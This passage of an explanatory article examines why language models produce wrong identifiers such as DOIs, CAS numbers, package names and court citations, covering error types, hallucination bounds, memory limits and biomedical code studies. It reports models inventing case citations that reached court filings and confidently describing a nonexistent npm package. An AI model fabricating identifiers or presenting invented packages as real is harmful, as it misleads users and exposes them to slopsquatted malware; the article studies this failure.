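# Arbitrary Identifiers and Language Model Errors

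## What an arbitrary identifier is and how one can be wrong

An identifier is a string of characters that someone assigns to one thing so that people or machines can find it. Scholarly papers have digital object identifiers (DOIs), court cases have docket numbers, chemicals have registry numbers, and software packages have names. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often write identifiers. Many of these look right but refer to nothing or to the wrong thing. A lawyer may then cite a case that no court decided, or a developer may try to install a package that nobody published. Researchers usually count these errors as hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.

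The thing an identifier points to is its *referent*. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2025), the international standard for DOIs, uses the same word for the objects that DOIs identify. A *registry* is the list or service that determines which identifiers exist and what each one refers to. Usually one organisation runs it and makes the final decisions. CAS, the Chemical Abstracts Service, for example, describes itself as "the source and final authority" for the numbers it gives to chemical substances.

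A language model has no such list inside it. It produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, point out that developers designed these models to predict tokens, but people increasingly use them to store and retrieve information. Unless a model uses a search tool to look up a DOI, it generates the digits the same way it generates the surrounding words, without checking a registry. It starts with "10." because every DOI starts that way, then continues with whatever is likely to follow.

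### Form and reference

The CAS number of caffeine is 58-08-2. Every CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups: two to seven digits, then two, then a single check digit that follows from the others. WebElements' *CAS Registry number* gives the rule. Leave out the last digit, multiply the next one to the left by 1, the one after that by 2, and so on, and add up the results. For caffeine this gives

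8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52,

and 52 ends in 2, which is the check digit.

The string 58-09-3 has the right format, and it also passes the check, because 9×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 53, which ends in 3. The check digit is good at catching typing errors, but it can't show whether a number belongs to any substance. WebElements claims too much when it presents the calculation as a way to see whether a number is "authentic". Exactly one final digit fits any set of earlier digits, so one made-up number in ten passes by luck, and anyone who knows the rule can make up numbers that always pass.

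A string is *well-formed* if it obeys the format rules for its kind, and both people and language models can learn that form from examples. An identifier's reference is its link to a particular thing, such as the link between the CAS number 58-08-2 and caffeine. CAS assigns numbers in sequence as new substances enter its database, and states that a number "has no chemical significance". Someone who knew caffeine's structure and the CAS numbers of a thousand other substances still could not derive caffeine's number. The number is arbitrary in the sense that it cannot be worked out from anything else one knows.

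Systematic chemical names, unlike arbitrary identifiers, can be derived from rules. *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) uses aspirin as its example. "Aspirin" is a trivial name, which has to be learned like any other word. The same molecule is also called 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid under the naming rules of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, and it has a SMILES string, which represents its atoms and bonds in a line of text. A chemist can derive both from a drawing of the molecule, and can reconstruct the drawing from either one. Such content is *compositional*, meaning that rules applied to its parts determine whether it is correct. A model can still get a systematic name wrong, but a reader can find the mistake using only the rules.

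Models answer questions about a molecule's structure better from a name built from that structure, but they recall facts people have attached to the drug, such as what it treats, better from its trivial name. Saadi and Wang asked seven models about 896 drug molecules, changing only the name they used for the molecule. When they asked one chemistry model what a drug treats, it answered 38.8% correctly from the trivial name and 2.1% from the SMILES string, which is built from the structure. When they asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, it answered 76.7% correctly from the trivial name and 94.6% from SMILES. All seven models did better with the trivial name on the first question and with SMILES on the second.

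### Degrees of arbitrariness

Most identifiers fall somewhere between a CAS number and a systematic name. The codes of biomedical ontologies, which are controlled lists of terms, are at the most arbitrary end. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of the signs and symptoms of disease, tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia is HP:0001251. The letters show which list the code comes from, but the digits carry no information about the term, so the identifier is called *opaque*. Gene symbols are the usual contrast. TP53, for example, is a *lexicalized* identifier because it abbreviates the name of what it refers to, tumor protein p53. CAS numbers are slightly less arbitrary than ontology codes, since the last digit can be calculated from the others and the sequence roughly indicates when a substance entered the database.

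Arbitrary identifiers are deliberately opaque. DataCite, which registers DOIs, warns in *DOI Basics* that building meaning into an identifier is "always dangerous", because names change and the identifier must not. In *Avoid embedding meaning*, Soiland-Reyes (2016) gives the example of genes that researchers first identified by their association with a disease, before naming and function were treated separately. He allows an exception where the meaning cannot change, as with an InChI string, which both names a chemical and defines its structure.

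A DOI has a numeric prefix, which belongs to a publisher or other registrant, and a suffix that the registrant chooses almost freely. The ISO standard treats the whole DOI as an opaque string. Crossref's *Constructing your identifiers* tells publishers that any bibliographic details in the suffix will have no meaning within the system, but publishers include them anyway. For example, one paper in the journal *PLOS Biology* has the prefix 10.1371 and the suffix journal.pbio.2001414. A model whose training data includes a few hundred of that publisher's DOIs can correctly produce everything before the final digits, which identify the paper.

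Court citations are less arbitrary. "60 F.4th 1283" means page 1283 of volume 60 of the Federal Reporter, fourth series, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. The volumes run roughly in order of date, so the year of a decision narrows down the volume, but the page depends on the length of everything printed before it in that volume. Web addresses can mix words and codes in any proportion. *Use of globally unique identifiers (GUIDs) to link herbarium specimen records* gives the example of a specimen at Florida State University, whose address names the herbarium and then gives a nine-digit number.

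On GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, a project's address combines the owner's account name with the project's name, as in kavishdevar/librepods. The project name usually means something, but the owner's name often bears no relation to it. People remember the project name, so they ask a coding assistant to fetch "librepods" and leave it to supply the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) found that models got the owner wrong for 92% of recent trending projects. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in code written in the programming language Go. The models it tested had learned that Go packages are often hosted on GitHub, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they produced were made up.

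API endpoints, the addresses where a web service accepts particular requests, are mostly made of plain words. A shop's programmers might make a customer's orders available at /customers/42/orders or at /orders?customer=42. Both follow common conventions, so one has to read the documentation to find out which works.

Package names are the hard case because they are partly arbitrary even though they consist of meaningful words. For example, programmers refer to a popular Python machine-learning library as sklearn in their code, but they should install it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, as scikit-learn. Someone who knew the library well but had never installed it could reasonably guess either name. Many people guessed sklearn. According to PyPI (2022), a package with that name was downloaded about a fifth as often as scikit-learn, though it existed only to keep malicious actors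 from using the name. Timing also matters, because under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, whoever registers a name first keeps it, even if an unrelated project that uses the same name elsewhere becomes much better known.

Identifiers can be arbitrary in two ways. Some have no meaningful connection to what they name, so HP:0001337 could just as well have stood for ataxia. Others suit what they name, but so would other names that nobody chose. A programmer can often guess what a package does from its registered name, but cannot tell from a description of the package which of a dozen sensible names was registered.

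### Four outcomes

An identifier can have the wrong form, refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, or become wrong when the world changes.

A *malformed* identifier breaks the rules for its type. The number 58-08-3 is malformed because its check digit doesn't match the other digits. Published references can contain cruder errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of fabricated references in papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, includes one that ends "URL or arXiv ID to be updated" where the identifier should be. Malformed strings do not always come from a model, though. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, classed 154 citations as broken links and labelled them hallucinations. The corrected version traces 116 of them to stray text that the audit's software attached to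 a DOI after PDF extraction dropped a space. Another 33 were truncated.

A *nonexistent* identifier is well-formed, but the registry has not assigned it to anything. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test in which a user in a hurry asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. No such package exists, though each part of the name is familiar to JavaScript programmers. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. The same request fooled 16 of the 17 models in the study. Because the user supplied the false name, the test measures how readily models accept an invented name, which differs somewhat from how often they invent one.

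A *misdirected* identifier exists but belongs to something other than what the writer meant. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked models to fill in missing references in medical texts. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, an index of the medical literature. In court filings, the case the writer meant may not exist. The petitioners' lawyer in the Tenth Circuit's *Picon-Diaz v. Bondi* (2026) relied on *Rodriguez-Romero v. Garland*, 60 F.4th 1283, supposedly a 2023 decision of the same court. The judges could not find the case and thought a generative AI tool was the likely source. The citation leads to a page of *United States v. Wesley*, a real 2023 Tenth Circuit decision about a prisoner's motion for compassionate release.

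Similar near misses appeared earlier in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, the best-known early case of this kind. Judge Castel (2023) checked the citations inside a bogus opinion that a lawyer had submitted, and three of them led to real decisions from the right court and year but with different names. The bogus opinion's docket number also belonged to a different case. One would expect these errors from a system that has learned which volumes cover which courts and years but has no actual case to cite.

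The more of a scheme's possible identifiers are in use, the more likely a wrong guess is to be misdirected rather than nonexistent. Ten digits, one of them a check digit, allow about a billion well-formed CAS numbers, and the CAS registry lists more than 300 million substances. Roughly three in ten well-formed numbers should therefore belong to a substance, so a wrong guess will often be misdirected. This is even more likely in printed law reports, where nearly every page of a volume belongs to some case. Sensible package names, by contrast, far outnumber registered ones, so a wrong guess is more likely to be nonexistent. Checking whether an identifier is registered will catch a nonexistent one like dotenv-vault-lite, but not a misdirected one like the identifier that leads to the orthodontics paper.

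The last outcome is an identifier that was correct but has since changed or passed to someone else, as often happens with web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked dead links against the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Of the addresses that OpenAI's research agent cited, 10.1% did not load. The archive had copies for 6.6%, so those pages had once existed. It had none for the other 3.5%, which probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may be real pages that nobody saved. Software package names can also go out of date. Installing scikit-learn under the name sklearn worked for years but has produced an error since December 2023, so a model that learned the command from an older tutorial repeats advice that no longer works.

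Takeover is worse than decay because the identifier still works. In *Identifiers for the 21st century*, McMurry, Juty and colleagues (2017) state that an identifier must never be reassigned to an altogether different thing, and give the example of a chemist who uses the wrong chemical because a new one was given an old number. PyPI is less strict and lets a different project take an abandoned project's name if the owner cannot be reached, there has been no release for a year, and several other conditions are met. Anyone can register a vacant name, including attackers who register names that models invent, a practice known as slopsquatting.

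### A distinct failure or an ordinary one

Are wrong identifiers a distinct kind of failure, or are they ordinary errors about rare facts?

One argument for treating identifier errors as a distinct kind is that a model can learn an identifier's form without learning what it refers to. A model sees enough DOIs to learn their form thoroughly, but it may see a particular DOI next to its paper once or never. With many other obscure facts, partial knowledge helps. A model that knows only that a minor painter was French can guess that the painter died in France, and will usually be right. It has no comparable basis for guessing the digits of a CAS number, and a number with one wrong digit is as useless as one that is entirely wrong. If this explains the errors, models should get opaque codes wrong more often than meaningful names, even when they have seen both equally often.

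On the other view, errors in identifiers need no separate explanation. A local politician's birthday is also impossible to derive, and models get birthdays wrong too. This view attributes the errors to low *exposure*, meaning that the identifier rarely appeared together with its referent in the training data. Caffeine's identifying number appears in many catalogues and safety sheets, so a model has many chances to learn it. The number for a substance that only three papers mention is as hard to recall as anything else about that substance. Identifiers seem special only because so many of them are rare.

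Pericharla and colleagues, who trained a model on biomedical codes and gene symbols, think popularity and lexicalization both play a part. Separating the two requires comparisons that hold exposure constant and vary only the identifier's opacity. Package names are hard for either account to explain, because their parts are common words that a model has seen many thousands of times, and that familiarity makes an invented name convincing.

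## Why arbitrary facts cannot be inferred from training data

A mathematical theory supports the view that wrong identifiers are ordinary errors about rare facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model whose probabilities match its training data must produce false statements at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to questions and answers. Its main example is people's birthdays, but the argument applies equally to a DOI or a CAS number.

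### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A systematic fact follows from rules that a model could learn from other examples. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get Kalai and Vempala's example, 572 < 120523, right without having seen the two numbers together. An arbitrary fact, such as their example of what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, follows from no such rule. It could not be inferred from descriptions of other lunches, however many there were.

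Models sometimes get systematic facts wrong, but a better model can get them right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Reasoning would not let a model recover a CAS number it had never seen.

The 2024 proof requires a strict form of arbitrariness, in which all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true, given everything in that data. Whole DOIs don't meet this condition, because a candidate with the right publisher's prefix is more likely to be correct than one without it. The final digits of a DOI come much closer to meeting the condition.

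### Estimating what the data leave out

A model can memorise the arbitrary facts it sees, so its error rate depends on how often it will need one it has not seen. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate how often they will come up. The chance that the next example states a new fact is roughly the share of existing examples whose fact occurs only once.

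If one example is removed from the training data, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact occurred once. The *singleton rate* is the share of examples whose fact appears in none of the others. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate.

The singleton rate is a share of examples, which can differ a lot from the share of distinct facts. Suppose ten examples state one fact seven times and three other facts once each. The singleton rate is 0.3, although three of the four facts appear only once.

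### From judging answers to producing them

The 2025 proof starts with a task that looks easier than answering a question. The model is given a question and a proposed answer, and must classify the answer as valid or invalid. Half of the proposed answers are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer is classified as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. If questions differ in how many wrong answers they have, the proof uses the smallest number.

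Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies them as valid or wrong. The model accepts an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above a cutoff, so it will sometimes write the wrong answers it accepts. Now suppose it rejects valid answers that make up 20% of the training data. If its probabilities match the data, it must also place about 20% of its probability on answers below the cutoff. Very little of this can go to valid answers, since there are few of them and each gets a tiny probability, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

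The paper applies this to arbitrary facts through an idealised world, the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random to be correct, independently of all other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training data contain no mistakes. If the data never give the answer to a question, the language model can only guess whether a proposed answer is correct, so it misjudges half of the proposed answers to such questions. Doubling the resulting rate of misjudgment gives an error rate close to the share of facts that are missing from the data. The singleton rate estimates that share.

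### The bound

The result for the Arbitrary Facts model is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer when questions are as frequent as in the training data, and sr is the singleton rate. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and min|E| is its smallest value across all questions. The 2 in the numerator counts the two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The term containing N allows for chance in which examples the training data include, so that the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the data.

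Suppose a model learns from N = 100 million statements that link things to seven-digit codes like those of the Human Phenotype Ontology, and 20 million of the links appear only once, so sr is 0.2. The square root of N is 10,000 and ln N is about 18.4, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. The table compares these codes with birthdays for the same N and sr.

| | Seven-digit code | Birthday |
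|---|---|---|
| Possible wrong answers | 9,999,999 | 364 |
| Singleton rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Subtracted for valid responses | 0.0000002 | 0.0055 |
| Subtracted for sampling luck | 0.0146 | 0.0146 |
| Error rate is at least | 0.185 − δ | 0.180 − δ |

(A real registry would need an eighth digit to give 20 million things a code each, but that would change only the seventh decimal place.)

A well-calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of these answers wrong in both cases. Kalai and colleagues also show that this bound is nearly as high as possible. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate would be at most about 0.201 for both codes and birthdays. One in 365 of its guesses at an unseen birthday would be right, which lowers its error rate by only about 0.0005. Most of the gap between 0.185 and 0.180 is therefore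 due to the proof being loose.

The theory treats identifiers much the same as other arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, though it distinguishes both sharply from systematic facts. An identifier may have ten million possible values instead of a birthday's 365, but this mainly eliminates lucky guesses, which are already rare for birthdays.

### Testing the singleton rate

The sampling term is small only for large datasets. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.90, so the 2025 bound guarantees almost nothing. Experiments at that scale can still test whether errors rise with the singleton rate.

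Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by varying how often records repeated, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose.

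Bigram models make errors in an unusually simple way, by joining parts of different records that share an item. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied similar toy models and found that false statements closely tracked all statements absent from the training data. This held even though the setup violated a core assumption of the theory.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (further trained) small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less. Invented birth dates and employers are arbitrary in the same sense as identifiers, so this is a fairly close test of the theory, though the models were far smaller than current ones.

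Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, used newer and larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In their materials experiment, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's structure, and had to give the exact formula. They trained models on sets of 10,000 examples whose singleton rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the singleton rate rose, gpt-oss-20b gave both correct new formulas and false ones more often when tested on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data.

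Correct answers also rose with the singleton rate for materials added to the database later and in a second experiment on editing DNA sequences. More singletons usually mean more varied data, which could have explained the trend, so the researchers held the number of different element combinations at 5,000 and varied only how many appeared once. Correct answers still rose with the singleton rate. However, the researchers counted a material as a singleton if its combination of elements appeared once, which is looser than counting individual facts because one combination can form several materials.

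The correct new formulas are a problem for the original theory, because a model would almost never produce a new true statement if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore suppose that some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. If each plausible statement has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of true to false statements among them lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). Statements with an even chance of being true give, on average, one true statement per hallucination. For a seven-digit code, the chance is one in ten million, which gives 9,999,999 hallucinations per true statement. Package names should fall in between, because a sensible guess sometimes matches a real package.

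### Calibration and further training

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. The bound applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, and the argument that δ should be small is about base models.

Kalai and colleagues define δ over all the answers to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff from the judging task. It is the difference between how often the model writes those answers and how often they appear in the training distribution. If δ were large, the model could predict the text better by scaling the probabilities of all those answers up or down together. Training rewards better prediction, so it should already have made that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The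 base model was well calibrated, and the model became less so after reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards preferred answers.

A model can therefore avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Suppose a model memorised every code in the example above and otherwise answered "I don't know". It would make no errors, but its δ would be about 0.2, because it would decline to answer questions that the training distribution answers. The bound would then fall below zero. For this reason the 2025 paper calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models, although the usual way of scoring tests rewards further-trained models for guessing.

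Miscalibration does not guarantee fewer errors, though. Miao and Kearns deliberately induced it by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times. When they did this at the end of training, the hallucination rate of a small T5 model fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but ordinary training would have improved it. The same treatment made GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Those models improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, by 8–10%. Since GPT-2's design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the 40% figure is a poor guide to the method's effect on them.

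Users may also ask different questions from those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate. It would if users asked about more obscure things than the data cover, but users who ask mostly for the DOIs of famous papers should see fewer errors than the bound suggests.

### More than one right answer

The Arbitrary Facts model allows one correct answer per question. This fits a request for the DOI of a particular paper or the install name of a particular library. It fits badly when a programmer asks for any package that does a certain job, because several packages may qualify.

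The more general theorem in the 2025 paper covers such questions:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V|/min|E| − δ.

Here err_iiv is the error rate in the judging task, and max|V| is the largest number of valid responses to any question. If a request has 20 valid responses and 100 plausible wrong ones, the theorem subtracts 0.2, which equals the entire singleton rate in the earlier example. Package names also carry meaning, so a model may judge unseen names better than chance, which lowers err_iiv. A model may still invent package names often, but this theorem does little to show that it must.

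### Published references and limited storage

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theorem explains invented references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. If almost every reference appears more than once in the training data, the singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate.

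This argument is stronger for titles than for identifiers, because a CV may list a paper without its DOI, and a model can learn the DOI only from text that gives both. But many DOIs appear beside their papers in several places, and the theorem does not explain why a model would get those wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them. The memorising algorithm in their proof keeps every fact it has seen, however many there are, which no real model can do.

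Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts and found that they could store at most about 2 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which a model can only memorise, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. A seven-digit code takes about 23 bits, so the model could store roughly 600 million of them if it stored nothing else. The CAS registry's 300 million numbers, at about 30 bits each, would fill almost two-thirds of the model's capacity.

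Real models have to store much more than codes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Much of that capacity may never be available for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that training uses a model's capacity for grammar and other regularities first, because these improve its predictions most. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented personal profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time on people who appeared four times in the training data, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. None of these people were singletons, so the statistical bound does not explain the errors.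 Total capacity may not explain them either, because at 2 bits per parameter the larger model had room for more than a thousand bits per profile, far more than a few biographical details need. Four appearances may have been too few for the models to learn the facts.

### What a full memory does

*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) combines missing facts and limited storage in one formula. A model's error rate is at least the share of questions it has seen times the lowest error rate its storage allows on them, plus the share it has not seen times the error rate from guessing. If every answer is a random digit, storing each one perfectly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 answers. A model with only 160 bits for 500 such answers will get at least 65% of them wrong, even if it has seen them all.

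Researchers tested this by training Qwen3-8B to link random strings to digits, while limiting how much of the model the training could change. With few links, the model recalled nearly all of them. As the number grew, errors rose towards 90%, the rate for guessing. The rise came later when training could change more of the model, or when several questions depended on the same underlying fact. DOIs have some of this structure, since a model can store a publisher's prefix once for thousands of papers, but it has to store the final digits separately for each one.

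Guo and Li analyse an idealised setting in which false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and a model trained on every true statement assigns each statement a confidence that it is true. They prove that the most efficient use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every true statement and to a fraction q of the false ones, rather than to forget some facts and give them low confidence. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact. No confidence threshold can remove those false statements without also removing the true ones.

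The number of possible wrong answers matters much more here than in the statistical bound. With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. This leaves nearly 10,000 wrong answers that the model cannot distinguish from the right one for a seven-digit code, and an average of about one wrong date for every three people for birthdays. Leaving about one wrong answer per question takes about 23 bits for a code and 8.5 for a birthday.

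Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and, in separate runs, 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the models used 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates they reached. They did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers, but the false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so knowing the prefixes could not help. The models also only had to judge numbers. A model that has to write a number will rarely pick the right one if thousands look equally good.

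A model with limited storage could get identifiers wrong more often than birthdays that appear equally often in the training data, because identifiers contain more information. A phone number of the same length as an identifier should be just as hard. A gene symbol such as TP53 should be easier, because the model can predict part of it from the protein's name and has less to store.

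## Whether opaque codes fail for reasons other than rarity

Models write gene symbols such as TP53 far more accurately than opaque codes, but they have also seen gene symbols far more often. The studies so far change the kind of identifier while keeping the subject matter roughly constant, but this also changes how often models have seen the identifiers.

### Three schemes compared

The October 2025 preprint by Pericharla and colleagues compares phenotype codes, Gene Ontology codes and gene symbols. The Gene Ontology lists terms for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. The preprint used only the list of cell locations, in which the nucleus is GO:0005634. The models had to match gene symbols with the names of the proteins the genes encode.

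The researchers counted how often each identifier appeared in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They ranked the identifiers in each scheme by this count, divided each ranking into twenty equal bins and drew ten term-identifier pairs from each bin. This gave 200 training pairs per scheme, ranging from the most used identifiers to the least. They then tested three models on these pairs and on the remaining terms.

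GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of phenotype terms and 35.6% of Gene Ontology terms, and the right symbol for 95.3% of proteins. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, scored 0.4%, 2.4% and 73.7%. Every model did worse when given the identifier and asked for the term, with GPT-4o scoring 0.2%, 18.4% and 59.7%. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that papers usually put a code after its term, so models get more practice at predicting codes from terms than the reverse. Terms are also longer than codes, and only an exact match counted as correct.

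The samples are balanced within each scheme but not between schemes. A mid-ranked gene symbol may appear in hundreds of papers, while a mid-ranked phenotype code may appear in one or none. The sampled gene symbols averaged about 1,900 mentions each in PubMed Central, and the phenotype codes averaged 1.1. The preprint reports this as a 200-fold difference, but its averages give about 1,700-fold. The baseline scores therefore can't show whether symbols are easier because they resemble names or because they are common.

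Fine-tuning was meant to help with this by giving each scheme the same amount of new exposure. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each set of 200 pairs, with five differently worded questions per pair and 20 passes through the questions. On the training pairs, the model gained correct answers for 77.0% of the Gene Ontology codes, 24.0% of the gene symbols and 2.5% of the phenotype codes. It already knew most of the other gene symbols. On unseen pairs, it gained correct answers for 0.7% of the Gene Ontology codes, 7.0% of the gene symbols and 0.3% of the phenotype codes. When asked for the protein name from the gene symbol instead, it gained correct answers for 13.9% of unseen pairs.

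Pericharla and colleagues conclude that only gene symbols generalize, meaning that training on some pairs improves performance on others. But their measure counts only gains. Fine-tuning also made the model forget 4.6% of the unseen gene symbols and 6.0% of the unseen protein names, so the net improvements were 2.4 and 7.9 percentage points. For Gene Ontology codes, the losses on unseen pairs exceeded the gains.

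A model can improve on unseen gene symbols by working out part of a symbol from the name, as with SOD1 for superoxide dismutase 1. It can also get better at retrieving symbols it learned in its original training, which is the explanation Pericharla and colleagues favour. Some of the gain may also come from learning to answer in the expected format. None of these helps a model produce the digits of HP:0001337 if it has never learned them.

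### Two identifiers for the same genes

The published version of the study, from April 2026, has a better comparison. HGNC, the committee that approves names for human genes, gives each gene both a symbol and a number, such as TP53 and HGNC:11998. Pericharla and colleagues asked the models for both identifiers, given the same gene names, so differences in how well the models knew the genes could not affect the result. They also enlarged each training set to 600 pairs and drew on all three branches of the Gene Ontology.

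| Identifier | Average mentions in PubMed Central | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 8B: newly right, trained pairs | Llama 8B: newly right, unseen pairs | Llama 8B: newly wrong, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | 9,309 | 98.7% | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Gene Ontology code | 8.9 | 33.3% | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Phenotype code | 1.0 | 8.8% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| HGNC number | 1.0 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

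GPT-4o gave the correct symbol for 98.7% of the gene names but the correct number for only 8.5%. A lack of information about the genes therefore can't explain its errors on the numbers, but rarity still could, because the symbols appeared about 9,000 times as often as the numbers.

Opacity cannot explain why the model learned some opaque codes better than others. HGNC numbers, phenotype codes and Gene Ontology codes are equally uninformative about what they refer to, and the model had the same number of training pairs for each. Yet it learned 42.8% of the Gene Ontology codes, 20.7% of the phenotype codes and 1.2% of the HGNC numbers.

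Earlier exposure partly explains which codes the model learned during fine-tuning. Within each ontology, the codes it learned had appeared more often in the literature than those it failed to learn, with averages of 15.0 and 3.1 mentions for Gene Ontology codes, and 2.5 and 0.6 for phenotype codes. Fine-tuning seems to work best on links between terms and codes that a model has already partly learned.

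Rarity explains the poor result on HGNC numbers less well, because they averaged 1.0 mention, the same as the phenotype codes. But the spread of the counts implies that a single HGNC number received at least a third of all the mentions, so a typical one may have had none. The model still got that heavily mentioned number wrong after training. Length doesn't explain the poor result either, because HGNC numbers have at most five digits and phenotype codes have seven. One possibility is interference. HGNC also issues the gene symbols, which a model has learned much better, so a request for a gene's HGNC identifier may push the model towards the symbol.

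The two versions of the study also show how much such results depend on the training set. With 200 pairs, the model learned almost none of the phenotype codes, and the preprint treated them as too rare to consolidate. With 600 pairs and three times as many training steps, it learned a fifth of them. The share of Gene Ontology codes it learned fell from 77.0% to 42.8%, perhaps because the new sample included two more branches. Models can memorise opaque codes with enough training, so a low score after one training run is weak evidence of a fixed limit.

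### What the embeddings measure

Pericharla and colleagues also looked for the effect of opacity inside the model. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. They ran each term and each identifier through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the final embeddings of its tokens into one list of 4,096 numbers. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

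In the preprint, protein names had an average similarity of 0.54 to their own gene symbols and 0.48 to other symbols. For phenotype and Gene Ontology codes, the matching code was no closer than any other. The published version found the same for HGNC numbers, but the symbols for those genes were again closer to their names.

This is good evidence that the model relates TP53 to tumor protein p53 but treats HGNC:11998 as just another number. It is weaker evidence about why models get codes wrong. The model learned 77% of the Gene Ontology codes in the preprint's training set even though their embeddings had shown no such similarity before training, so a model can recall a code without that similarity. Averaging also hides differences between codes, because every phenotype code begins with the same characters.

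The similarity may itself result from exposure. The preprint argues that an identifier becomes lexicalized at a tipping point, once a model has seen it with its term often enough. Three schemes are too few to locate a tipping point, and TP53 would share letters and digits with its name even if nobody had ever used the symbol. But if the argument is even partly right, embeddings cannot be used to separate the effect of opacity from that of rarity.

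### How well exposure predicts success

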